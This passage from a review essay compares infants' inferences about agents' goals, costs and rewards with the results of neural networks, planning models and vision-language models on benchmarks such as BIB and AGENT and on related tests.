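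Schlingloff and colleagues point out that the babies may have thought the banana behind the high wall was better, because the agent had worked harder for it. The agent never refused a wall, so its choices set only a lower limit on each banana's value. Suppose the high wall takes 5 units of effort and the low wall takes 1, and that any value up to 10 is equally plausible beforehand. If the bananas must be equally valuable, a perfect chooser will certainly take the one behind the low wall. But if their values can differ, the banana behind the high wall is worth between 5 and 10, and the other is worth between 1 and 10. The probability that the banana behind the low wall has the higher utility is then only 72%. The calculus still favors the choice that takes less effort, but by less than the experiment's design suggests.

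Another explanation is that babies don't compare the two options. They may represent the agent's goal and the most efficient way to reach it, but ignore the option it passes over. That would explain why they succeed when an obstacle disappears and there is only one goal. It is harder to reconcile with the 2017 results, where babies had to keep track of two targets.

In another experiment by Schlingloff and colleagues, an agent consistently chose a banana over a strawberry, or the reverse, and then had a choice between one and three of its preferred fruit. An observer who assumes that agents prefer more of what they like should expect the agent to take three. The babies looked longer when it took three than when it took one (19.3 seconds against 15.0, p = .058). The group of three was new to them, so they may have been responding to its novelty.

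The evidence is more positive for older babies. Rose Scott and Baillargeon found in 2013 that 16-month-olds looked longer when a person chose between two identical objects and took the one that needed more steps to reach. *Better Together* reports that 14-month-olds looked longer at the less efficient of two ways to achieve the same goal (10.3 seconds against 8.1, p = .018), although telling them apart doesn't require comparing goals.

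In *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal…*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues (2024) measured where 48 babies aged 14 to 16 months looked before an agent chose between a near ball and a far ball. The babies looked at the near ball for 60.6% of the time they spent looking at either ball, reliably above half. The researchers conclude that babies expect the agent to choose the goal that is easier to reach, but the evidence is mixed. Babies might look at the nearer thing because it is close to the agent, so the researchers also showed the scene without the balls. The babies then spent 53.5% of the time looking at the nearer door, and when the researchers compared the two conditions directly, they found no evidence of a difference.

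The 2022 danger experiments are the closest follow-up to the 2017 study, but largely the same research team ran them. The agent made identical jumps over trenches of different depths, so only the consequences of a fall varied. Thirty-two 13-month-olds looked longer when the agent later chose the target for which it had risked less (24.6 seconds against 21.5, p = .039). Thirty-two 10-month-olds showed no reliable difference (19.5 against 19.2 seconds, p = .202). Liu and colleagues suspected that younger babies lack experience of walking and falling. But the two age groups did not differ reliably from each other on this task (p = .422), so the results don't establish that the ability develops between 10 and 13 months.

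Inferring how much an agent values a goal from the effort it makes to reach it is therefore a reasonable standard for machines, although the supporting evidence comes mainly from one team. There is much weaker evidence that 10-month-olds predict an agent will choose whichever of two goals takes less effort.

### Strong desire or great strength?

The limits in the worked example depend on knowing how much effort each wall takes the agent to cross. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that the same action can take one agent more effort than another. If one agent crosses a high wall and another refuses, the first may want the goal more or may just be better at climbing.

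Watching more choices between walls and goals can't always resolve this. Suppose every reward and cost is multiplied by the same positive number k:

kR − kC = k(R − C)

An observer can infer how much an agent values a goal only relative to the effort of reaching it. If all values and efforts double, a positive utility stays positive and the best plan stays the best, so a perfect chooser makes all the same choices. For example, if the walls take 6 and 10 units of effort to cross instead of 3 and 5, the same choices imply that goal A is worth between 6 and 10 instead of between 3 and 5.

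Allowing for mistakes doesn't solve the problem either. The probability of crossing depends on β(R − C), so doubling every reward and cost and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model for BIB avoids this ambiguity by giving a step the same cost for every agent. The model infers that an agent that takes detours is careless, but the agent's choices would look the same if walking had a low cost for it.

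An observer can rank how much an agent values targets A and B without knowing how hard it is for the agent to get over a wall, as long as the same agent faces the same kind of wall for both. The infant experiments meet this condition, because the circle goes over a medium wall for one target and refuses an identical wall for the other. But if A were behind a wall and B across a gap, the observer would need to know how hard getting over the wall is for this agent compared with jumping the gap.

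If an observer already knows what an agent prefers, the agent's choices can reveal how much effort each option takes. In an experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, five-year-olds learned that one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and another liked both equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children tended to choose the one that preferred crackers. That puppet would take the cookies only if the extra effort of reaching the high box at least offset its preference for crackers. For the puppet that liked both equally, any extra effort would be enough, so its choice reveals little about its ability to climb.

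An observer can misread effort in other ways. A person who climbs a mountain to reach a hut may care about the climb more than the hut. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people usually assume agents dislike effort and want the outcome, and consider other explanations when this one fails. People also act on the rewards they expect, which may differ from the ones they get. Someone who works hard to get an unfamiliar fruit shows how good they expect it to be, but may dislike it once they taste it.

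### AGENT's cost-reward test

The cost-reward scenario in *AGENT* closely follows the 2017 infant design. In two familiarization videos, the agent overcomes a medium obstacle to reach one object but gives up at a harder one. In the other two, it overcomes an easy obstacle to reach the second object but gives up at a medium one. The obstacles include walls, platforms, ramps and chasms. The test shows both objects together for the first time. The agent goes to the object it values more in the expected video and to the other object in the surprising video.

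There are two types of test. In the first, the agent faces either no obstacles or equally hard ones. In the second, a harder obstacle stands in front of the less valued object, so the agent has two reasons to choose the one it values more.

Shu and colleagues compared BIPaCK with ToMnet-G, a version of ToMnet that represents each scene as a graph of its objects. BIPaCK has a built-in assumption that agents maximize reward minus cost, while ToMnet-G learns how agents behave from the training videos. The table gives pairwise accuracy.

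| | Equal cost | Unequal cost | Both types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adult | 82% | 91% | 87% |
| ToMnet-G, trained on everything | 82% | 97% | 89% |
| ToMnet-G, tested on the type left out of training | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| ToMnet-G, trained only on the other three scenarios | 55% | 95% | 75% |
| BIPaCK, trained on everything | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| BIPaCK, tested on the type left out of training | 88% | 100% | 94% |
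| BIPaCK, trained only on the other three scenarios | 83% | 100% | 92% |

ToMnet-G's overall score of 89% looks slightly better than a single adult's, but a model can pass the unequal-cost tests without using the familiarization videos if it always expects the agent to avoid the harder obstacle. Shu and colleagues found that ToMnet-G relied on this shortcut in similar goal-preference trials. It probably did so here too, because without any cost-reward training it scored 95% on the unequal-cost tests but only 55% on the equal-cost ones.

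The equal-cost tests better measure whether a model inferred how much an agent values a goal from the effort it makes to reach it. ToMnet-G matched a single adult on these tests when its training included such trials. It may have learned how agents' effort relates to what they value, or only a pattern specific to these videos. Its score of 48% after training only on unequal-cost trials favors the second explanation. In those trials, the right answer was always the object that was easier to reach, so the network could succeed without learning anything else.

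The reverse failure has a similar explanation. When ToMnet-G trained only on equal-cost trials, its training data never showed an agent choosing between objects behind different obstacles. It then scored 48% on the unequal-cost tests, although avoiding the harder obstacle would have been enough to succeed.

BIPaCK's accuracy changed little across these conditions because its central assumption didn't depend on the training trials. Its lowest score was 83%, about the same as a single adult's, on the equal-cost tests after training without the cost-reward scenario.

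Neither type of test requires a model to estimate how much more the agent values one object than the other. A test of that would have to make the more valued object harder to reach. In the worked example, A is worth between 0 and 4 more than B. If every value within the original limits is equally likely, a perfect chooser should choose A 88% of the time when reaching it takes 1 more unit of effort than reaching B, and 13% of the time when it takes 3 more. A benchmark could vary the extra effort and check whether a model's prediction switches from A to B at about the right point.

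AGENT also doesn't test whether a model can distinguish desire from strength, because each trial involves one agent and two objects. A suitable test would show two agents crossing the same wall to reach a goal, after showing that one climbs easily and the other struggles. The observer should infer that the weaker climber probably values the goal more. The SIMPLE model, which Ying and colleagues tested on their animations, accounts for agents' strengths together with their goals, so a model like it might be able to make this inference. A model that assumes climbing takes every agent the same effort would wrongly infer that both value the goal equally.

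## How do language and vision-language models do?

Some vision-language models from early 2026 predict about as often as adults do that a living actor will follow its usual object, but others from the same period don't. The older or smaller models tested alongside them did no better than chance. Results on judging how much an agent values something come mainly from models that newer ones have replaced. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a BIB or AGENT score, or a test on the barrier experiment, for a current language or vision-language model, so the most direct comparison with babies is missing.

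### Questions instead of surprise scores

Researchers test a vision-language model by asking it what will happen next, what the agent wants, or how much the agent likes an object. The model answers in text, so they can't measure prediction error as they do with the networks trained on BIB. A language model without vision also needs a written description of the scene.

Questioning a model differs from testing a baby, who only watches, because a question implies that there is something to work out. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues found in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023) that changing a few characters in a prompt could alter a model's answers. Some models also favor a particular answer letter. To cancel out this bias, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues asked every question in *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) at least ten times, with the answers in different orders.

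A model's explanation does not reliably show how it reached its answer. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to justify its judgments and found factual mistakes and illogical statements in its explanations, even where its ratings resembled people's.

These tests often show models a few still frames instead of a full video. Treger and Ullman gave each model two frames per second, up to a total of ten. That is probably enough to show a girl walking to a cake, but a brief event, such as one shape touching another, could fall between frames.

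### Astronauts, helpers and hinderers in still pictures

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested GPT-4V and three small open models, and added Claude 3 Opus in a later revision. These models are now out of date, but the study is still a useful record of how early vision-language models performed, because it used tasks that psychologists had already given to adults.

One task has 47 pictures of an astronaut crossing colored terrain, sometimes to collect a care package. The viewer rates how hard each terrain is to cross and how much the astronaut values each package, the kind of inference the naive utility calculus describes. The models' ratings were only weakly related to people's. Claude 3 Opus came closest on the value of the packages, but even that relationship explained at most 11% of the variation in the ratings. Some models gave every picture the same rating.

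The other task has 24 pictures of a red agent that must reach a star within ten moves while a blue agent pushes or pulls boxes. People largely agreed on whether the blue agent was helping or hindering. The coefficient relating one person's ratings to the average was 0.93, where zero means no relationship. The best model's coefficient was 0.19, and Claude 3 Opus's was −0.25, so its ratings tended to be the opposite of people's. The models also did poorly when asked whether the red agent would have reached the star without the blue one. Each picture had to show all the moves in a scene, which may have made both questions harder.

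The models did worst in intuitive psychology, one of the study's three domains. In the other two, intuitive physics and causal reasoning, GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus did better than chance on some tasks. For example, GPT-4V was slightly better than chance at judging whether a tower of blocks would stand, which people judged correctly only 66% of the time.

In Schulze Buschoff and colleagues' results, "Bayesian" refers to the statistical method they used to compare models with people. They did not measure how well the models' answers fit the Bayesian models that psychologists had proposed for these tasks. They conclude only that the poor match leaves room for such theories.

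### Intentions, viewpoints and gaze

The next generation of models did much better at naming people's intentions in pictures. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 37 models on two sets of questions in *Vision Language Models See What You Want But Not What You See*. One set, IntentBench, covers people's intentions in 100 pictures, mainly of ambiguous everyday situations. Every model beat the chance level of 25% on it, and GPT-4o came close to human accuracy.

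PerspectBench has 241 items based on Jean Piaget's three-mountain task, in which a child picks the photograph that shows what someone on another side of a model landscape sees. Children can usually do this by age seven or eight. In Gao and colleagues' version, a doll looks at a group of cans. No model scored above chance, which was about 29%, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

The models scored below chance. Gao and colleagues argue that a model that couldn't make out the pictures would have guessed, so the models must have been reporting their own view instead of the doll's, as young children do. The low scores point to a systematic error, but a model could make the same error by choosing whichever picture looked most like the one in front of it, without considering the doll.

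The high scores on IntentBench don't show that the models can infer goals from movement. A single picture doesn't show a sequence of choices, and the setting often suggests the answer. For example, someone standing at an open refrigerator probably wants food. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that models could rely on such associations, and that similar pictures may be common in their training data. IntentBench includes some cartoons like those in the infant experiments and AGENT, but the published results don't include separate scores for them.

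Viewpoint matters for goal attribution because an agent can't reject an object it doesn't know about. When an agent reached for the only toy it could see, the babies in Luo and Baillargeon's experiments didn't treat the reach as a choice. A model that can't tell what an agent sees might treat it as one.

Gaze is another clue to what an agent sees, and often to what it wants. In *Can Vision Language Models Infer Human Gaze Direction?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) photographed two actors looking at one of two to four objects on a table. They varied the camera angle, the number of objects and the distance between them, then asked which object the actor was looking at. Guessing would be right about 42% of the time. The 65 human participants were right 91% of the time, but 94 of the 111 models did not do reliably better than guessing, even though a score of about 45% would have been enough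 with 900 photographs.

Even the best models were right only about half the time. Five of them did worse when there were more objects or the objects were closer together, but changing the objects or the wording made little difference, so they weren't simply guessing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models used the direction of the head and ignored the eyes. The five included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both long superseded, so the study doesn't show that current models have the same weakness.

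### Following an object or returning to a place

The most direct results from 2026 come from Treger and Ullman's videos, in which two objects trade places after an actor has gone to one of them. In three of the four model families, the newer or larger model was much better at predicting that a living actor would follow its object, but in the fourth, Claude, the newer model did worse.

GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the old place even for living actors, the same mistake the averaging network made on BIB. The models' scores with living actors ranged from 35% to 85%. Each score comes from 100 videos and has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so chance can't explain the whole range.

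Treger and Ullman also asked the models whether each actor was animate, and the models answered correctly 98% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that most of the models could identify a living thing but did not infer that it would follow its goal. They write that six of the eight models scored between 35% and 53% with living actors, but their table shows five. The conclusion holds for those five, but not for GPT-5.2 or Qwen 3.5 Plus, which scored above the adults' 75%.

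The researchers also say that babies get about 75% correct on a similar task, and call this high compared with the models. However, Woodward's looking times can't be converted into a percentage of correct answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did especially poorly on the animations by Ying and colleagues in which two agents compete for one circle. The planning model SIMPLE started from the exact paths of the agents and objects, whereas Gemini had to find them in the video, so Gemini's errors could come from vision as well as inference.

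Video models can do well on everyday scenes after special training. Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (*IntentVLM*, 2026) trained one copy of a video-language model to propose several possible goals for a person's actions, and another to choose among them. The system reached up to 80% accuracy on questions about people's intentions, matching human performance. The researchers assumed that people in the videos were neither deceptive nor pursuing impossible goals. Everyday scenes can also offer clues to likely goals before anyone moves, such as a kettle on a kitchen counter.

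*Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) describes a related benchmark for wearable devices such as smart glasses. The model has to infer the wearer's goal from what the device records. This tests how well a model uses context to work out what help someone needs, not whether it expects a person to keep choosing the same object or take the shortest route.

### Judging goals, costs and rewards

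Ying, Truong and colleagues gave three newer models the astronaut pictures that Schulze Buschoff and colleagues had used. They also gave them an older task about a student choosing between food trucks, some of which are out of sight, and a set of mazes in which a player collects colored keys to open doors and reach a gem. The table shows the correlation between each model's ratings and people's average ratings, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together.

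| Judgment | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash, given symbols | o3 | Inverse planning on the same symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronaut: value of packages | −0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | −0.17 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Food trucks: what the student wants | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Food trucks: what the student believes | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
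| Maze: each key opens one door | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Maze: each door needs two keys | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Maze: keys are reusable | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Maze: keys open doors of another color | 0.11 | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Maze: two players cooperate | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The last column is for a system in which Gemini 2.0 Flash translates the scene into symbols and a separate program does the inverse planning.

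On four of the five kinds of maze, o3 agreed with people about as well as one half of the human participants agreed with the other half. An observer has to consider which route an efficient player would have taken to judge a goal in these mazes, so the results are good evidence that a vision-language model could use an expectation of efficiency by 2025, at least when the instructions explained the rules and listed the possible moves.

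On the astronaut task, o3 estimated well how hard terrain was to cross but estimated the value of packages poorly. This may be because a detour around a terrain directly suggests that the terrain is hard to cross, while judging a package also requires estimating what the astronaut gave up to get it. Ying, Truong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

On the astronaut and food-truck tasks alone, o3's average correlation is 0.53. Its average over all nine rows of the table is 0.63, which the paper's text mistakenly gives as its average on the classic tasks.

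### Have the models read the experiments?

Large models train on text and images from the internet, including papers about infant goal attribution and sometimes the experimental materials. If this lets a model answer a test question from memory, researchers call it contamination, and a high score is weak evidence of how the model would judge a new scene.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues consider contamination very unlikely in their study. They argue that the problems require reasoning, and that the human answers are mostly in separate data files that someone would have had to match to the pictures. The argument about data files is fairly convincing for 2023, but the one about reasoning is weaker, because a model that has memorized an answer doesn't need to reason. In any case, memorization can't explain why the models did so badly.

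Familiarity with the infant studies is a more serious concern for models that succeed. Treger and Ullman made new videos, so the models could not have memorized the answers, but a model might recognize the design and recall that babies expect the hand to follow the toy. Recall seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some of the highest scores were for pushed actors. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted that pushed actors would return to the old place in 90% of videos, while Woodward's babies had no clear expectation about inanimate objects.

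Changing a familiar task gives better evidence. Each maze with altered rules has a visually identical counterpart with the ordinary rule, so a model that ignored the instructions would give the same answer to both. In one pair, the player skips some nearby blue keys and heads for a key farther away. If a key opens only one door, this suggests that the player wants gem B, because someone who wanted gem A would have taken a closer key. If keys are reusable, the distant key can open both doors on the way to A, and people rated A and B about equally likely.

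The o3 model got this pair backward. It rated the two gems about equally likely when keys worked once, and favored B when they were reusable. Its correlation with people was also lower across the reusable-key mazes (0.52) than across those with the ordinary rule (0.73), though there were only 16 reusable-key mazes and the confidence intervals overlap. The model did well with the other altered rules, so it hadn't simply memorized how the ordinary mazes work. It also agreed with people less on the older published tasks than on most of the new mazes, the opposite of what memorized answers would produce.

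Another approach is to test models that weren't trained on the research. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) turns classic developmental experiments into written tasks for "baby" language models, which are trained mainly on the kind of language young children hear. If a model is trained only on conversations between caregivers and children, its training data won't include descriptions of Woodward's experiment.

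Researchers could also build tests in which the standard answer is wrong. They could adapt Luo and Baillargeon's one-object experiment, in which babies formed no expectation about the agent's later choice. A model that had only learned "agents follow their usual object" would still confidently predict a choice. The test would need to let the model answer that both choices are equally likely.

### Failures of vision and failures of inference

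A model can give the wrong answer because it misread the scene or because it read the scene correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. Misreading is common. *BabyVision* (2026) tests basic visual abilities, such as telling similar shapes apart and tracking things, with 388 questions designed to depend little on language, and models did substantially worse than people. None of the questions is about goals, but a model needs to track a moving shape to work out where it was going.

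Simple questions about the same picture can help show whether a model misjudges a goal because it misreads the picture. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues asked their models to count the care packages before asking what the astronaut wanted. Most counted badly, so their poor judgments may have come from poor vision. GPT-4V counted much better, but its judgments still differed from people's. Treger and Ullman's animacy check also rules out one kind of visual error, but a model may still have missed that the objects had traded places. Asking which object the girl reached, and where that object is now, would test this.

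Ying, Truong and colleagues provide stronger evidence by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash a symbolic description of where everything was and what each action did, so the model no longer had to interpret the pictures. Its judgments improved on most of the mazes but hardly changed on the astronaut and food-truck tasks. The symbols must have contained enough information, because inverse planning on the same symbols produced judgments close to people's. On those two tasks, then, this model's main problem was inference. They did not run the same comparison with o3, so its low score on the value of packages could still come from problems with either interpreting the pictures or inference.

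Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o also had trouble with vision. When the same team asked them to describe the scenes in words, their descriptions were often inaccurate or incomplete, and another program that reasoned from those descriptions became unreliable.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, built a test that presents the same events as video, text, or both. Two agents move between three rooms, and a closed door stops an agent from seeing what happens next. The questions are about beliefs, but the design would work just as well for goals. A model that fails with the video but succeeds with the text has a problem with vision, while one that also fails with the text probably has a problem with inference.

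The researchers also found that simple classifiers could often detect, from the internal activity of two small open models, whether a statement about an agent's belief was correct. Shifting the activity in the direction the classifiers had identified improved the models' answers. So a model may also fail because it doesn't use information it already has. Researchers could use BIB's data files to make a similar comparison for goals, by showing a model the frames of an episode and separately giving it the coordinates.

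In the more recent *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan and colleagues compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. Even the commercial models, including GPT 5.3, did not do well at mentally rotating shapes. Working out what a doll sees from the other side of a table may require a similar ability, so the failures on PerspectBench could partly reflect weak spatial reasoning. LEVANTE-bench also has stories about other people's minds, but they concern beliefs and emotions and don't test goal attribution.

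### Video models that do have surprise scores

Some large pretrained video models predict what comes next, so researchers can test them with surprise scores, as they do with the BIB networks. V-JEPA, a family of models from Meta, predicts an abstract summary of the coming frames instead of their exact pixels. In November 2026, Xu and Cai studied four of these models in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*. The test videos show possible and impossible physical events without agents, so the study doesn't test goal attribution, but its results show how a surprise score can mislead.

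The usual score averages the prediction error over the whole scene. Xu and Cai also measured the error only where and when the impossible event became visible. In one pair of videos, the error there was 0.069 higher for the impossible event, which is the right response. Averaged over the whole scene, it was 0.017 lower, so the usual score would count the pair as wrong.

The whole-scene score can also be right when the model is not more surprised at the impossible event itself. For one early version of a model trained on videos from cameras worn by young children, this happened in 19 of the 66 pairs that the score got right. The two methods disagreed on 43 of the 150 pairs in total. The model's accuracy was below 50% by either method, so some of the correct answers were probably luck.

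The same check would be useful for BIB. If a video model gave a higher surprise score when an agent went to the wrong object, researchers could see whether the extra error was around the agent or in an unrelated part of the frame.

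## Does the assumption of rational agents have to be built in?

A machine doesn't need a hand-written planner to attribute goals, because the judgments of some large vision-language models match people's about as well as people's match one another's on some tasks. But small networks trained only on a benchmark do much worse than models with a planner on new kinds of scene. Newer hybrids keep the assumption that agents are roughly rational and use language models for most of the rest. Psychologists have a related dispute about babies, which began well before the benchmarks.

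### Two accounts of where babies' expectations come from

Elizabeth Spelke argues that babies have core knowledge of agents, a few abstract expectations that appear early and don't depend on the baby's own actions. Gergely and Csibra likewise argue that babies assume agents act efficiently, and that this assumption covers actions no baby can perform. Woodward and Jessica Sommerville argue that babies learn what a reach is for by reaching, then interpret other people's reaches the same way.

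The timing fits Woodward and Sommerville's view. Liu (2021) notes that babies start to see other people's reaches as goal-directed at about 5 months, around the age when they learn to reach and grasp. But much else changes at that age, so researchers needed a way to give babies experience of reaching and grasping early.

Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) did this with the Velcro "sticky mittens" described earlier. They gave 3-month-olds about 200 seconds with a teddy bear and a ball, either before or after the babies watched a version of Woodward's reaching experiment. Only the babies who used the mittens before watching looked longer when the hand went to the new toy. Babies who had made more contact with the toys also responded more strongly to the change of goal.

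*The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) reviews 17 follow-up studies and reports six independent samples in which mittens training affected how babies responded to other people's actions. One study recorded brain activity in 4-month-olds who saw a hand reaching toward or away from an object. After the training, their brain activity differed between the two, which normally happens only from 5 or 6 months.

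The evidence that the mittens improve babies' own reaching is much weaker. Van den Berg and Gredebäck found five studies with independent data. Three reported some benefit, though not always on the same measure. In one of the others, babies reached more after practicing with mittens that didn't stick. *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study* later gave babies two weeks of daily training at home and found no increase in reaching or grasping. The training therefore seems to change how babies see a reach without reliably making them better at reaching. This weakens the case that motor skill is what matters, though a few minutes of practice could still teach babies that touching a toy with a hand makes something happen to it.

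Supporters of core knowledge point out that the learning is narrow. According to Liu and colleagues, trained babies attributed a goal to another person only if that person wore the same mittens and touched the same toys. A baby who had acquired a general concept of a goal should also apply it to new toys.

In 2013 Amy Skerry and colleagues tested whether mittens training affects babies' expectation that people act efficiently. Three-month-olds watched a person reach over an obstacle for an object, and then the obstacle disappeared. Babies who had used sticky mittens responded to the needless detour, but babies whose mittens didn't stick did not. Skerry and colleagues concluded that babies expect efficient action even without the training. On their account, the training helps babies identify the goal, which they need to know before they can judge whether a path to it is efficient.

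The 2019 experiments by Liu and colleagues support part of this account. Untrained 3-month-olds expected an efficient reach if the person's touch visibly changed the object, so mittens training is not necessary for this expectation. Training may still help, because a combined analysis of the 2013 and 2019 experiments found a larger effect in trained babies.

Woo raises a more basic objection to the idea that babies learn about goals from their own actions. If a baby experiences its own reach only as light, sound and movement, we still have to explain how it comes to see that reach as having a goal. Babies also understand actions they have never performed. In one experiment that Robson and Kuhlmeier review, 6- to 8-month-olds saw a person get an object that was blocked by other objects. The babies looked longer when the person moved things out of the way unnecessarily than when the person's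 arm snaked around the obstacle, which no human arm can do.

Together, the studies suggest that babies can expect efficient action without having reached for things themselves, but that acting on objects helps them see what a reach is for. They don't show that the expectation is innate. A 3-month-old has had three months to watch people, and van den Berg and Gredebäck describe a version of the core-knowledge view in which babies learn about efficiency by watching. Researchers can control whether a machine learner gets that experience, which they can't do with a baby.

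### A network and a planner on AGENT

On *AGENT*, the neural network ToMnet-G does much worse on types of trial it was not trained on, while the accuracy of the planning model BIPaCK hardly changes. The table gives pairwise accuracy, and its last column also includes the cost-reward scenario.

| | Goal preference | Efficiency | Hidden obstacle | All four scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adult | 95% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
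| ToMnet-G, trained on everything | 84% | 98% | 89% | 90% |
| ToMnet-G, tested on the type left out of training | 75% | 66% | 69% | 65% |
| ToMnet-G, tested on the scenario left out of training | 71% | 65% | 73% | 71% |
| BIPaCK, trained on everything | 99% | 97% | 90% | 96% |
| BIPaCK, tested on the type left out of training | 98% | 97% | 86% | 94% |
| BIPaCK, tested on the scenario left out of training | 98% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

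ToMnet-G scored 90% overall, similar to human performance, but it did poorly on the trials closest to Woodward's experiment, where both objects were equally easy to reach. It got only 57% of those pairs right, even after training on such trials. It got 100% when the less preferred object was behind a harder obstacle, where the shortcut from the cost-reward tests also works.

ToMnet-G scored worst on the trials in which the surprising video shows an agent moving straight through a wall. When trained without those trials, it got 5% of pairs right, so it nearly always rated the impossible path as less surprising than the possible one. The network probably learned to expect straight paths, because they are correct in most of the remaining efficiency trials, where the obstacle is gone, out of the way or has an opening. When it trained on the other three scenarios instead, it got 85% of the same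 pairs right. More varied training can therefore produce a better rule, even if the scenes are less like the test.

Unlike ToMnet-G, BIPaCK has a built-in planner, a built-in physics engine and a built-in assumption that every goal is an object. Both models receive the true state of the scene, so vision can't explain the difference in their results.

Because the two models differ in all three respects, comparing them can't show which difference matters most. The physics engine alone might account for BIPaCK's success on the wall trials, since it rules out moving through walls. The assumption that goals are objects might be enough to explain its success when the objects swap places. Researchers could find out by changing one part at a time, for example by adding places to BIPaCK's possible goals or by measuring effort as distance instead of force. They could also give ToMnet-G a physics engine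 but no planner. The planning model SIMPLE became much worse at identifying unrelated goals when its designers removed its physics, which suggests that physics matters, but SIMPLE is a different model and was tested on different animations.

BIPaCK also has less to learn from the training videos than ToMnet-G, since it only adjusts a few settings while ToMnet-G has to learn everything about agents. Shu and colleagues write that training from scratch on AGENT alone won't work, but they don't conclude that a planner must be built in, because they think a model could use either built-in assumptions or knowledge acquired from other data.

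### Which training helps with which test?

Bortoletto and colleagues tested the effect of experience more systematically with the training combinations described earlier. The first row below gives IRENE's pairwise accuracy after training on all four kinds of background episode, and the other rows give the change in percentage points for some smaller combinations. The efficiency and instrumental-action columns each average three versions of the task. The table omits the preference test because IRENE always scored near chance on it.

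| Training episodes | Multi-agent | Inaccessible goal | Efficiency | Instrumental action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 74.9% | 85.8% | 94.7% | 71.5% |
| Single-object | −26.0 | −7.9 | −6.3 | +15.8 |
| Preference | −26.2 | −40.3 | −39.1 | −2.7 |
| Multi-agent | −23.5 | −12.4 | −12.4 | +2.6 |
| Instrumental | −23.7 | −20.0 | −15.6 | +0.3 |
| Preference and single-object | −23.0 | +0.9 | +0.1 | +8.2 |
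| Preference and multi-agent | +6.1 | −25.0 | −9.6 | +4.8 |
| Preference, multi-agent and single-object | +1.7 | −7.9 | −1.4 | +8.9 |
| Preference, multi-agent and instrumental | −23.5 | −12.5 | −8.0 | +0.6 |

The clearest pattern is in the efficiency column, where every combination that includes single-object episodes, from which a network learns about finding paths, scores higher than every combination without them. Preference episodes, which involve no pathfinding, are the least useful on their own, but adding them to single-object episodes raises efficiency to the level of full training.

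Training on episodes that resemble a test doesn't always improve performance on it. After training only on multi-agent episodes, IRENE scored close to chance on the multi-agent test. Those training episodes contain only one object, so a network can't learn from them that different agents prefer different things. Adding preference episodes raised the score to about 81%.

This explanation is incomplete, however. Adding instrumental episodes to that successful pair lowered the score to about chance, and adding single-object episodes as well restored it. The keys and barriers in instrumental episodes should not make it harder to track which agent prefers what. The result suggests that IRENE's success on this test depends more on the details of training than on a stable ability to track preferences.

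The instrumental-action average is also misleading. Training IRENE on the best three-way combination without instrumental episodes raised the average from 71.5% to 80.4%. But the published scores on the two versions where the agent doesn't need the key imply that IRENE then got only about 64% right when the barrier blocked the object, compared with 83.5% after full training. IRENE had therefore learned something about blocked objects from the instrumental episodes, but training on them also led to more errors in the easier versions.

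### More experience, or different experience

IRENE's background episodes all come from one grid world, so its failures might reflect narrow experience rather than a missing assumption. A stronger test would train a network on something closer to what a child sees.

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) did this for physical understanding. It trained a model on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children, roughly three months of waking life. The model is given one whole frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and it predicts the rest of the second frame. Because the first frame already shows what things look like, the visible patches of the second mainly show how they have moved.

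After training, the researchers test the model by changing its input slightly and seeing how its predictions change. To find the edges of an object, for example, they shift one small patch of the object and see what else the model predicts will move with it. This requires no labeled examples. The model identified which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy, and it scored nearly perfectly on most kinds of short event in which a hand moves one or two objects. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

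The same training experience wasn't enough for every model design. The video model V-JEPA 2 did much worse on the hand events when trained on the children's videos than in its standard form. Aw and colleagues' model also did substantially worse when they hid equal shares of both frames. They call their position "architectural nativism", meaning that the learning method and the procedures for asking questions are built in but knowledge about the world is learned.

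This makes it more plausible that a model could learn the physics that BIPaCK has built in, but it is not evidence about goals. The model compares two frames less than half a second apart, so it couldn't retain which object an agent chose in eight earlier trials. In addition, the children were between 5 months and 5 years old, so most of the footage was recorded after the age when babies first expect efficient action.

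Large pretrained models provide more direct evidence. In Treger and Ullman's study, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus expected a living actor to follow its object at least as often as adults did. In the maze tests by Ying and colleagues, o3 matched people well on four of the five kinds of maze. None of these models has a hand-written planner, so the assumption of rational agents doesn't have to take the form of one.

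But their success doesn't show that a learner could discover the assumption by watching things move. The models were trained on enormous amounts of text in which people explain one another's actions by their goals. That text may have supplied the assumption that a programmer would otherwise build in.

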